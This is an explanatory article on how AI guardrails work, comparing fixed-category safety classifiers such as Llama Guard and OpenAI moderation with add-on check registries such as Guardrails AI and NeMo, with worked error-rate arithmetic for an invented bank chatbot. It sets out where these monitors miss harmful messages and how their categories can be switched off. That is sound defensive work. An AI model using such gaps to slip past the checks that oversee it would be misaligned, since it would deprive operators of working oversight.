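# Fixed hazard categories versus add-on checks in AI guardrails: predictability and coverage

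## What are hazard taxonomies, safety classifiers and check registries?

A guardrail is software that inspects the text going into or coming out of a language model and allows, flags or blocks it. Companies that open a chatbot to the public cannot control what users type. Liao points out in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* that the safety features built into models also differ between vendors. Some companies therefore run a classifier, a model that sorts text into a fixed list of harms. Others choose separate checks from a catalogue and add more as needed. A newer design gives a model a written policy each time it judges a piece of text.

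An imaginary bank has a support assistant that receives 100,000 messages a day. The assistant must not give instructions for self-harm or help anyone commit fraud, rules that almost any company would want. Under the bank's own rules, it also must not give investment advice or talk about competitors. A customer who asks whether to buy gold is doing nothing harmful, but the bank does not want a chatbot to answer.

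### Where a guardrail sits and what it returns

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five positions for checks, called rails, in the company's NeMo Guardrails library. An input rail runs before the model and can reject a message or mask the personal data in it. A retrieval rail filters the documents that a system fetches to inform its answer. A dialog rail keeps a multi-turn conversation on a permitted course. An execution rail examines tool calls, the requests through which a model makes other software act. If the bank's assistant could freeze a card, an execution rail could check which card. An output rail examines the answer before the user receives it. Input and output rails are the most common.

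Liao traces one input check through a gateway run by Cloudflare, a network-services company. The gateway relays requests from applications to model vendors. A user asks one of OpenAI's models how to steal company data without being caught. The gateway first sends the prompt to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which marks it unsafe under category S2, Non-Violent Crimes. The customer has set that category to "block", so the gateway returns an error message and the request never reaches OpenAI. If the customer had chosen "flag", the gateway would have marked the prompt and sent it on. The classifier labels the prompt, and the customer's settings determine what the gateway does with it. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide also suggests routing a request for review, or intervening with the accounts that submit flagged content.

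*Taxonomy*, a reference page for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, distinguishes several forms of verdict: a plain flagged-or-not answer, separate verdicts for each category, a category code such as Llama Guard's S2, a numerical risk score, a grade against a rubric, and a span, meaning the position of the offending characters. Spans suit personal data because software can use them to delete an account number and leave the rest of the message alone. Scores let the operator adjust the threshold for flagging a message, which is not possible when a guardrail returns only a yes or a no.

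### A list of harms, and a line within each

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) write in *Llama Guard* that anyone building a safety classifier first needs a taxonomy of risks and a set of guidelines. A *hazard taxonomy* is a list of named kinds of harm, each with a definition, that a classifier or benchmark uses as its categories. The *guidelines* define which content is allowed and which is disallowed within each category.

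The original Llama Guard taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues observe that two taxonomies could match perfectly while their policies set different thresholds for a violation. Under Llama Guard's self-harm guideline, for example, when a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources is a violation, even an entirely supportive one. Another company could keep the same category and allow the supportive reply.

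The bank's self-harm rule clearly fits a category in this list. Fraud has no category of its own and would probably fall under criminal planning, which covers crimes that fit no other category. No category covers investment advice or competitors. Inan and colleagues call the list a "sample" taxonomy and say there is no single standard, so these gaps are not an oversight.

Guidelines also have to specify whose messages they cover. Inan and colleagues treat classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, but the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

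### Three designs

A *fixed-category classifier* is a model trained on data labelled under one hazard taxonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the method. Developers collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a policy written beforehand. The classifier infers the boundary between safe and unsafe from what the unsafe examples have in common, without receiving the policy itself, so a developer who changes the policy must retrain the model. These classifiers can, however, be accurate, fast and cheap to run.

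Hosted moderation services such as OpenAI's belong here, and so does Llama Guard, although its categories can be edited to some extent because they also appear in the text it receives at each run. According to the *Llama Guard* page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, a later version uses 14 categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. They run from S1, Violent Crimes, to S14, Code Interpreter Abuse. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

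A *check* is one separately installed test of a prompt or an answer. Depending on the product, it may be called a validator, rail, scanner or plugin. A *check registry* is a catalogue of checks with a framework that installs, orders and runs them. For example, the catalogue in *Guardrails*, from the same Mozilla.ai library, has detectors for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), personal data, answers that the supplied documents do not support, and off-topic messages. It also includes general-purpose judges that grade text against criteria the user supplies.

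The bank's house rules would need two different checks of this sort. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud division, uses the example of a bank that wants to avoid investment advice. The bank names the topic, defines it in up to 200 characters and can add up to five sample phrases. A guardrail can hold 30 such topics. AWS rules out exceptions in a definition, so the bank could not write "investment advice, except about our own savings accounts". It also advises against using a topic to catch names, so for competitors the bank would need a word filter, which matches a specific list of words and phrases.

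A check registry can include fixed-category classifiers, so a company that uses a registry may also be running one of these classifiers. The catalogue in *Guardrails* lists fixed-category classifiers with 12, 13, 14 and 22 categories alongside its other entries. OpenAI's *Moderation* check, one component of the company's guardrail framework, is its hosted classifier with a setting for which categories to apply. The registry design is distinct because the operator decides which checks run and can change that decision later.

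A *policy-reading classifier*, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, receives a written policy along with the content and judges the content by that policy. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that, in the library, the policy goes in as the system message, and the model reasons about the text and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", with no score. The bank could add its ban on investment advice to such a policy and later revise it without retraining anything. OpenAI recommends the design for new or changing harms, for nuanced subjects, and for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier. It also warns that the model can be slow and costly to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

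### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 daily messages call for a block, under either the general rules or the house rules. That share, 1%, is the *prevalence*. For brevity, "harmful" covers all 1,000, including the questions about gold. An invented guardrail produces these counts in a day:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
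| Harmless messages | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| All messages | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The standard measures, which Google defines in its teaching material for machine-learning developers, follow from the table:

- *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 900 / 1,000, or 90%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags: 1,980 / 99,000, or 2%.
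- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 900 / 2,880, or about 31%.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.46.

Because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, more than two thirds of the messages this guardrail blocks are ordinary customer questions, even though its false positive rate is only 2%. Precision depends on that ratio. On a test set that is half harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 98%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here because this guardrail scores 97.9%, while one that flags nothing scores 99%.

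Many classifiers return a score, and the operator picks a *threshold* above which a message is flagged. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses. If a higher threshold gave the bank's guardrail a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, another 100 harmful messages would get through each day, but the number of wrongly blocked customers would fall from 1,980 to 495. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what those 100 messages contain.

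F1 cannot determine the right balance between missing harmful messages and blocking harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, warns that F1 captures part of this tradeoff but doesn't show where the errors come from. A guardrail with 90% recall and 60% precision has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with 60% recall and 90% precision. At the bank, the first would miss 100 harmful messages a day and block 600 harmless ones, while the second would miss 400 and block about 67.

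### Staging, production and pinning

*Staging* is a copy of a system where a company tests a release before it goes to *production*, the system that users reach. *Dev/prod parity*, one of the Twelve-Factor App's well-known rules for building web software, requires developers to keep the two as similar as possible. For example, if a team develops on one database program and runs another in production, tiny incompatibilities can make code that passed its tests fail for users.

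With a guardrail, the equivalent of the database may be a model version or a number in a settings file. *Pinning* means fixing the exact version of a model, template, threshold or check so that it cannot change unnoticed. (The template is the fixed text placed around the content a classifier receives.) OpenAI's *Moderations* reference lists the same kind of classifier under "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can come to refer to a newer version, and under "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which pins the model. Amazon's service lets developers pin a whole configuration. According to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*, the developer edits a working draft, takes a numbered snapshot when satisfied, and has the application call that snapshot.

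The same guardrail parts can give different verdicts on the same input, since a language model's answer can vary from one run to the next. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that change when only the run changes or, for a classifier that reads a policy, when only the policy's wording changes.

### The tradeoff

Fixed lists have a common engineering argument in their favour, and the same argument carries their price. Laid out in steps, it runs:

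1. A test in staging is worth something only if production treats the same messages in the same way.
2. Each movable part of a guardrail, whether a model version, a threshold, an installed check or the order in which checks run, is a place where staging and production can differ.
3. A single classifier with a fixed list has fewer movable parts than a collection of checks that keeps growing.
4. So the fixed list makes behaviour in production easier to predict from staging.
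5. But a guardrail reliably catches only the kinds of content that some category or check describes, and each addition brings another movable part.
6. So a company that wants more predictability must accept less coverage, and the reverse.

The first two steps apply the parity rule to guardrails. The third and fourth rely on a broader preference for small systems. Google's *Simplicity*, a chapter by the company's reliability engineers, argues that every line someone changes or adds can introduce a defect, that smaller projects are easier to test, and that engineers should avoid surprises in production. The chapter is about software in general, but it also praises systems whose parts engineers can change in isolation, which fairly describes a registry.

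*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) comes closest on coverage. It contrasts "static" guardrail models with "dynamic" ones. Static models, it says, are accurate on predefined harms but cannot take on a new policy without costly retraining. Dynamic ones accept any policy at run time but need larger models, respond more slowly and make more mistakes than a model trained for the task. The paper weighs flexibility against accuracy and speed, but does not consider staging.

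To illustrate the fifth step, suppose that 200 of the bank's 1,000 harmful messages concern self-harm, fraud and the like, and the other 800 break a house rule. A flawless classifier for the general harms would flag only the 200, a recall of 20% against everything the bank wants to stop. A topic filter for investment advice and a word list for competitors could catch many of the other 800, but the bank would then have to keep three components identical in staging and production instead of one.

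## How does a classifier with trained-in categories work, and how fixed are they?

Meta made the first Llama Guard in 2023 by further training Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose language model, on labelled examples of safe and unsafe chat. Like Llama 2, it receives text and generates text, but its replies are only a few words long. Its categories are both in its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and in a list that the developer sends with every message. A developer can rewrite the list in a minute, but this doesn't change the weights, so an edit works only as far as training taught the model to follow the list.

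### One message through the template

Suppose a customer of the imaginary bank types: "How do I copy my aunt's signature so that I can cash her cheques?" The bank's software wraps the question in a prompt, which Inan and colleagues build from four parts:

1. *The type of task.* An instruction tells the model to check the user's messages for unsafe content. To check the assistant's answers instead, the developer changes the wording from "User" to "Agent", and the same model does both jobs.
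2. *The guidelines.* The six categories and their guidelines appear as a numbered list, in which Criminal Planning is O3.
3. *The conversation.* This is the customer's question, with any earlier turns.
4. *The output format.* The verdict goes on the first line of the reply and any category codes on the second.

The correct reply is "unsafe", then "O3" on the next line. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit in which a language model generates text. The model computes a probability for every possible first token, and the probability of "unsafe" is the score. If the score is 0.96, the bank blocks the message with a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through with a threshold of 0.98. The category codes come after the first token and don't affect the score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents, still scores guard models this way,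 from one deterministic call.

Some software discards the score. For example, according to Mozilla.ai's Llama Guard page, the library's wrapper for Llama Guard 3 returns the verdict and the codes but no score.

Inan and colleagues use *one-versus-all* scoring to measure how strongly the message matches each category, which a single score for the whole list doesn't show. The developer puts only one category in the prompt, reads the first token, and repeats the run for each of the other categories, so six categories take six runs. The forgery question might score 0.97 with only Criminal Planning in the prompt and 0.03 with only Sexual Content.

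Now suppose the bank has a second assistant for its fraud investigators, who routinely ask about forged signatures. The bank deletes Criminal Planning from the prompt, renumbers the remaining five categories and sends the same question. The question no longer fits any category on the list, so the correct reply is now "safe" and the probability of "unsafe" should fall to about 0.05. (All these probabilities are invented.) A classifier that had only learned what harmful requests look like would still flag it.

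### How Meta trained the model to follow the list

Inan and colleagues built the training data from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They kept the first human message from each and had one of Meta's models write new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team, whose job is to provoke bad behaviour from models, then labelled every message and reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 examples, three quarters for training and the rest for testing.

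The number of prompts varies widely by category. Criminal Planning has 3,915, Guns and Illegal Weapons has 166, and Suicide and Self-Harm has 89. After the split, Llama Guard learned the bank's self-harm rule from fewer than 70 prompts, in addition to whatever Llama 2 had already learned.

Three changes to these examples made the categories switchable:

- For some examples, the developers removed a random number of categories that the text did not violate. The label stayed the same.
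- For others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe".
- They shuffled the category numbers from one example to the next and corrected the codes in the answers to match.

The second change does the most to make the model use the category list. With the first alone, a model could ignore the list and still get every label right, because removing an irrelevant category never changes the answer. Once some plainly harmful messages are labelled "safe" because their category is missing, the model has to compare the message with the list. Shuffling also keeps the model from memorising a code, such as O3 for Criminal Planning, and ignoring the words beside it.

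The 2023 paper's one-versus-all results are its closest test of switching categories on and off. Each run leaves one category on and five off, and counts a flag on any of the five as an error. With only Violence and Hate in the prompt and a threshold of 0.5, recall was 0.868 and precision 0.666, or roughly 380 correct flags and 190 wrong ones when scaled to a quarter of the dataset. About 1,250 test prompts violated some other category. Even if all 190 wrong flags fell on those prompts, around 85% of them passed as intended. The same calculation for weapons gives about 25 wrong flags and a pass rate above 98%. Switching mostly works, but less reliably for a category such as violence, which borders on kidnapping and arson under Criminal Planning. The fraud investigators can still expect some of their questions to be blocked.

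Inan and colleagues report their main results as the area under the precision-recall curve. A tester draws the curve by plotting precision against recall at each threshold, from strict to lenient. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and one that guesses at random has an area about equal to the share of harmful items in the test set. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764, and Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored 0.728.

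That comparison favors Llama Guard because Criminal Planning accounts for 58% of the harmful prompts in Meta's dataset, and none of the eleven categories in OpenAI's 2023 service covered crime in general. At a threshold of 0.5, the two had nearly the same precision (0.880 for Llama Guard, 0.874 for OpenAI), but OpenAI's recall was 0.250, compared with 0.864 for Llama Guard. Some of the prompts OpenAI's service missed described harms for which it had no category.

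### From fixed outputs to editable prompts

Engineers often describe a classifier's categories as fixed in its weights, which is true of some products but only partly true of others. Products can be ranked by how much a customer can change without retraining the model.

Hosted moderation services are among the least flexible classifiers. A developer sends OpenAI some text or an image and receives an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. Inan and colleagues describe such tools as having fixed output heads. A head is the last part of the network and has one output for each category, so the provider must train a new head to add a category. The bank can ignore the harassment score or pick its own threshold for self-harm, but it cannot supply its own definition of either category.

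The provider can change the list, though. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced the current model, which is built on GPT-4o and detects additional kinds of harm. It has two categories for illicit acts that were not among the eleven categories in 2023, and these would probably catch the forgery question today. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that customers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate.

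Fixed categories also don't guarantee that a classifier performs equally well on all of them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from tests at the model's release in September 2024. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Instructions for self-harm, a category that matters to the bank, scored 0.673.

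Microsoft's service on its Azure cloud has four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels*, its classifiers grade content in each category as safe, low, medium or high, and the customer chooses the lowest grade to flag or turns the category off. The settings table describes "low" as the least restrictive choice, although it flags the most content, so a team that relies on the description could choose the opposite of what it wants. According to Microsoft's *Foundry Safety*, customers can also train a new category from examples of what they want to block. This adds a classifier and leaves the four original categories unchanged.

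Perspective, a hosted classifier, scored text for toxicity, insults, threats and similar qualities when Meta tested it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and rules out direct help with migration. Customers of a hosted classifier depend on its owner both to keep the categories fixed and to keep the service running.

WildGuard, a downloadable classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, has no list of harm categories in its prompt. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used a taxonomy of 13 subcategories to produce training data. They gave GPT-4 a subcategory, its description and a narrower topic such as body shaming, and had it write harmful requests on that topic. The finished model answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful.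 According to Mozilla.ai's page *WildGuard*, the model has its own fixed instruction text and returns neither a harm category nor a probability.

In daily use, WildGuard therefore gives the bank less control than OpenAI's service, which has separate scores. WildGuard ranks as less fixed only because its makers published the weights and training data, so a company with the necessary staff can retrain it.

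Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes next and has a generative and a streaming version. The generative version works much like Llama Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that the prompt contains the task, the policy, nine categories, the conversation and the output format. But Mozilla.ai's page *Qwen3Guard* shows that the template supplies all this and leaves the user one setting. The model grades text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the user decides whether controversial text passes. The streaming version, described on the page *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, uses classifier heads to judge a reply token by token, which makes it more like the hosted services.

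Whether controversial text counts as unsafe makes a large difference to the scores. On prompts that OpenAI had labelled, the largest generative model had an F1 of 0.688 when it counted such text as unsafe and 0.813 when it let it pass. On Aegis, a dataset with stricter labels, the order reversed, with 0.914 and 0.760. The categories were the same in every case, and only the line between safe and unsafe within them moved. The Qwen team drew that line through the training data. In early trials, doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive about borderline cases. The team then trained a strict model and a loose one by varying the mix, and labelled as controversial the texts on which the two disagreed. A model can therefore learn a guideline for applying a category in training, even when the prompt names the category.

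*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a small guardrail against attacks such as prompt injection, has a similar design. Its standard interface inserts the complete policy and discards any system message from the caller. An integrator can change the policy by editing the template, but the developers caution that the new policy needs fresh validation and may need more training.

Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are at the flexible end of the trained classifiers. Meta trained Llama Guard on lists that varied from example to example, so removing a category is a normal operation for it. (Later versions have different categories, and some accept images.) *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a model that receives one written principle at a time, for example a definition of hate speech, together with the question whether the text violates it. The model answers "Yes" or "No". With the settings Google used in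 its tests, the score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Yes" and 0.20 to "No", the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Google gets one verdict across several harms by running the model separately for each principle and taking the highest score. A developer can switch a category off by skipping its run, which is cleaner than deleting a line from a shared list, but each active category requires another run. Google trained the model on six harm types and reports results for the four it targeted. The later *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images.

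| System | Where the categories are | What a customer can change without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13 fixed outputs | Thresholds, and which scores to use |
| Azure | Four fixed outputs, each with four grades | The grade that triggers a flag; each category on or off |
| Perspective | Fixed outputs | Thresholds, until the service closes |
| WildGuard | Training data only | Which of three answers to act on |
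| Qwen3Guard (generative) | Training data and a built-in prompt | Whether controversial text passes |
| Llama Guard | Training data and an editable prompt | The category list and its definitions |
| ShieldGemma | Training data and one principle per prompt | The principle |

Some newer models combine trained-in categories with policies that users write. The prompt in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of categories, followed by an optional slot where users of the full-size model can add a policy or redefine an existing category. By contrast, users write all the rules for policy-reading classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard and *DynaGuard* (2025).

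### What happens with someone else's categories?

An editable prompt is useful only if the model's verdicts follow the edits. Meta's main test of this, from 2023, used 1,680 texts labeled with OpenAI's taxonomy. Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard first with its own six categories, then with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions in the prompt, and finally with two to four examples added for each category. The examples included safe texts that looked harmful.

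| Set-up | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---:|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

Llama Guard, given examples in its prompt, outperformed OpenAI's moderation service on OpenAI's own labels without being retrained. Inan and colleagues conclude that adapting the model through the prompt is effective and takes few resources.

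The first row weakens that conclusion. Llama Guard scored 0.837 without OpenAI's taxonomy, and adding the taxonomy raised the score by only 0.010. OpenAI's dataset covers hate, harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and Llama Guard's original categories already include most of that, so the model had little to adapt to. The scoring was also lenient, because a flag in any category counted as a hit. If OpenAI had labelled a text as harassment and Llama Guard flagged it as Violence and Hate, the model got full credit.

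The scores fell when Inan and colleagues required the right category. They note that Llama Guard does not separate hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, as OpenAI's taxonomy does. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps. Google tested ShieldGemma on the same texts, using OpenAI's definitions in place of its own. The mid-sized model got a high score, 0.907, but the test has much the same weakness, because the model's training had mostly covered those harms.

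In Meta's second test, Inan and colleagues further trained both Llama Guard and the plain Llama 2 7B model on growing shares of ToxicChat's training data. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and chatbots, labeled for toxicity. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match the plain model trained on all of it.

This is useful to a company that has a few hundred labelled examples and wants its own classifier. It is weaker evidence that Llama Guard had learned something general about policies. Before any training on ToxicChat, Llama Guard scored 0.626, while plain Llama 2 produced only malformed answers and scored zero. Part of Llama Guard's lead must have come from its earlier training on the task and the answer format. Toxicity, like OpenAI's categories, also overlaps with the categories Meta trained it on.

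A later study used policies that differ more from the usual lists. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested several guard models on two sets of custom rules. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice alongside general safety and prompt injection. CoSApien has settings where the normal rules don't apply, such as games in which slurs are acceptable. These are the F1 scores, with the average on standard safety tests for comparison:

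| Model | Standard safety tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 0.832 | 0.604 | 0.755 |
| Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's guard model | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a general chat model | 0.774 | 0.746 | 0.822 |

WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 score almost the same on the standard tests, but on the custom rules WildGuard scores lower than a chat model not trained as a guardrail. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the drop to WildGuard's prompt, which has no place for the policy. The training data doesn't seem to be the cause, since a Llama 3.1 model that they fine-tuned on the same data, without reasoning steps, reached 0.871 on DynaGuardrail. That model also had a different base, however, which may account for some of the difference.

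The bank's ban on investment advice is closer to DynaGuardrail than to anything in Meta's tests. The bank could add a seventh category, "Investment Advice", to Llama Guard's prompt, and Inan and colleagues report some success with new policies. But when they varied the categories in the training examples, they only removed and renumbered the original six, so no example included an added one. The DynaGuardrail scores don't show whether the new category would work, because they pool financial advice with three other subjects and don't include Llama Guard. Before relying on the category, the bank would need its own test set, with questions about whether to buy gold and harmless ones about how to open a savings account.

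## How does a registry of add-on checks work?

The bank can install a separate check for investment advice instead of adding "Investment Advice" to Llama Guard's prompt and hoping that the model follows it. Guardrails AI, an open-source Python framework, has a public catalogue of such checks, which it calls validators. *The Guardrails Hub* lists 65 of them, ranging from Lowercase, which passes text only if it has no capitals, to validators that use a language model to judge the text. Sky Validator looks only for negative statements about a company called Sky Electric. Two others would suit the bank's house rules. Restrict To Topic keeps text on permitted subjects and off forbidden ones, and Competitor Check flags competitors' names and can remove them.

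### From the catalogue to a verdict

Developers install validators as ordinary Python packages from PyPI, Python's public package index. For example, the command for the personal data detector is `pip install guardrails-ai-detect-pii`, according to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0*. The PyPI packages replace a private registry, for which Guardrails AI set a final cutoff of August 6, 2026.

The developer then creates a guard, the object that runs the validators, and attaches each validator with its settings. A toxicity validator, for example, takes a threshold and can check text sentence by sentence. The developer also chooses whether the guard checks the user's messages or the model's answers. Each validator returns a pass or a fail.

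Some validators need information that is available only after a message arrives. Guardrails AI's *Validators* explains that the developer supplies this information as metadata, a set of named values passed along with the text. For example, when a customer asks about overdraft fees, a bank's software might retrieve the current fee schedule and pass it as metadata to a validator that tests whether source documents support the answer. If the schedule changes, an answer that passed before can fail.

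Each validator also has a setting for what happens after a failure. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* describes these options, apart from custom functions that developers write themselves:

- *Block.* `exception` raises an error for the application to handle, and `refrain` returns nothing in place of the answer. `filter` removes only the faulty field from structured data.
- *Repair.* `fix` substitutes corrected text, if the validator has a way to produce it.
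- *Ask again.* `reask` tells the model what was wrong and requests a new answer, up to a limit that the developer sets. `fix_reask` tries a repair first.
- *Log only.* `noop` records the failure and returns the text unchanged.

Guardrails AI illustrates these actions with a toy validator that searches for two swear words. If a model answers "damn you!", `fix` returns "you!", `refrain` returns nothing and `noop` returns the answer unchanged. The validator also matches swear words inside longer words, so `fix` would turn "a damning report" into "a ing report".

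Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* shows that log-only is the default. If the bank installs Competitor Check and forgets to change this setting, the check records every competitor the assistant mentions but doesn't stop any of those answers. For complex applications, Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions, so the application can respond according to which validators failed. Repair and re-asking also don't work with streaming, where the user receives an answer piece by piece as the model writes it.

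### NeMo Guardrails and its scripts

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails organises its checks by the five positions described earlier, from input to output. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, the library has 36 built-in rails, many of which connect to other companies' products. A rail can be as simple as a test for whether a text is longer than 100 characters, as in Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026).

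A built-in rail returns one of three decisions, which NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* defines as allow, block and transform. In a transform, the rail replaces the text before processing continues. The decision doesn't include a refusal message, which usually comes from a *flow*, a short script in Colang, NVIDIA's language for describing conversations.

The simplest flows are sequences of user and bot messages. In an example from NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, when a user greets the bot, it returns the greeting and asks how they are. The bank could write a flow in which a customer asks for investment advice and the assistant offers an appointment with an adviser. The flow always gives the same reply, but NeMo first has to recognise "Should I buy gold?" as a request for investment advice, and it can get that wrong.

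Flows can also run checks. For example, the flow in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* sends the user's message to Llama Guard and stores the verdict. If the message isn't allowed, the bot refuses to respond and the flow stops.

NeMo has two engines for running rails. LLMRails runs Colang flows. The newer IORails runs checks without Colang and doesn't support dialog or retrieval rails. By default, NeMo sends any configuration that IORails can't handle to LLMRails. The engines also treat rewritten text and errors differently.

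### Which checks are deterministic?

A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same text with the same settings. Whether a check is deterministic depends on how it works:

| Kind of check | Examples from the Hub | Same verdict every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern or word list | Regex Match, Secrets Present | Yes |
| Format or schema test | Valid JSON, Valid Length | Yes |
| Trained classifier | Toxic Language, Llama Guard | Normally, if the model, threshold and computing set-up stay fixed |
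| Language-model judge | LLM Critic, Politeness Check | Not guaranteed |
| Outside lookup | Valid Address, Endpoint Is Reachable | Only while the outside service gives the same answer |

(A schema specifies which fields a piece of data must have and what type of value goes in each.)

The Hub's labels are an unreliable guide to this. Its catalogue labels 21 validators "ML" (machine learning), eight "LLM" and one "Rule", and leaves 35 unlabelled. Ban List, which looks for banned words and close misspellings, is labelled "ML". Prompt Injection Detector has no label, although it gets its scores from a second language model. The bank would have to read each validator's description, and sometimes its code.

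Deterministic checks can still be wrong. The toy swear-word validator gets "damning" wrong every time, but because the mistake is repeatable, a developer can find it in a test. With a language-model judge, one passing test is weaker evidence about the next run. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* advises developers to choose the lightest control that meets their needs and to evaluate the whole configuration.

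### A fixed list inside a registry

The Hub also has a validator that runs the original Llama Guard, as Guardrails AI's page *Llama Guard* explains. The model's six categories appear as six policies. All six are on by default, and selecting one turns off the other five. In the Hub's example, only the illegal-drugs policy is on, and the validator passes a question about getting weeds out of a garbage bag but fails one about getting weed.

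The validator calls a remote server to run the model instead of running it on the bank's own machine. Guardrails AI's *Remote Validation Inference* gives August 6, 2026 as the shutdown date for the project's hosted servers, so after that the bank would probably have to host the model itself.

NeMo has its own Llama Guard rail, with the categories in an editable prompt file. NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration* describes how NeMo can also run validators from another company's registry, the Guardrails Hub, as rails. As long as Llama Guard receives the same text and prompt, its verdict shouldn't depend on how many other checks run beside it.

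### How false alarms add up

Most set-ups block a message if any check returns a verdict to block it. *Guardrail Behavior*, a manual page for the AISIX gateway, states this rule for every guardrail that applies to a request. Under this rule, the false alarms from each check add up.

Suppose the bank runs eight checks, each with a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, a harmless message gets through all eight with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92.3%. The other 7.7% are blocked. For checks with different rates f₁ to fₙ, the share of harmless messages blocked is

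1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

Errors may not be independent, however. If all eight checks make their mistakes on the same messages, the total stays at 1%. If no two ever make a mistake on the same message, it reaches 8%. With the bank's 99,000 harmless messages a day, the possibilities are:

| How the errors overlap | Blocked by eight checks | Blocked by nine checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completely | 990 (1%) | 990 (1%) |
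| Independently | 7,648 (7.7%) | 8,562 (8.6%) |
| Never | 7,920 (8%) | 8,910 (9%) |

In the independent case, the ninth check flags 990 harmless messages, but the other eight have already blocked about 76 of them, so adding it blocks about 914 more customers a day.

If the eight checks together catch 900 of the bank's 1,000 harmful messages, only 900 of the 8,548 blocked messages are harmful, a precision of about 11%. To keep the combined false positive rate at 2%, the same as the bank's hypothetical guardrail described earlier, eight independent checks could each have a rate of only about 0.25%.

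Real checks that look for similar things probably fall somewhere between complete overlap and independence. Two toxicity classifiers might both flag a customer who swears about a late fee. A card-number pattern and a politeness judge are less likely to wrongly flag the same message. The bank can find the total by running every check on one sample of harmless messages and counting the messages that get at least one flag.

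A false alarm can also block a customer's later, harmless requests. Many chat clients resend the whole conversation with every request, and by default an AISIX guardrail reads all of it, so an old message that matches a rule keeps triggering the block. AISIX has a setting that limits the check to the latest turn.

### A new check can only add blocks

Blocking a message when any check fails makes false alarms accumulate, but it also makes a registry easy to extend. If every check reads the original text, a ninth check can block messages that the first eight passed, but it can't change their verdicts or release a message they blocked. To judge the effect of adding it, the bank only has to examine the messages that the ninth check flags and the others pass.

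Adding a category to a single classifier can change its results for the existing categories. If the bank adds a seventh category to Llama Guard's prompt, the prompt changes for every message. The probability of "unsafe" could then shift for a message about self-harm, even though the self-harm guideline hasn't changed, so the bank would have to test the old categories again. If the bank adds a separate check for investment advice instead, Llama Guard's input stays the same.

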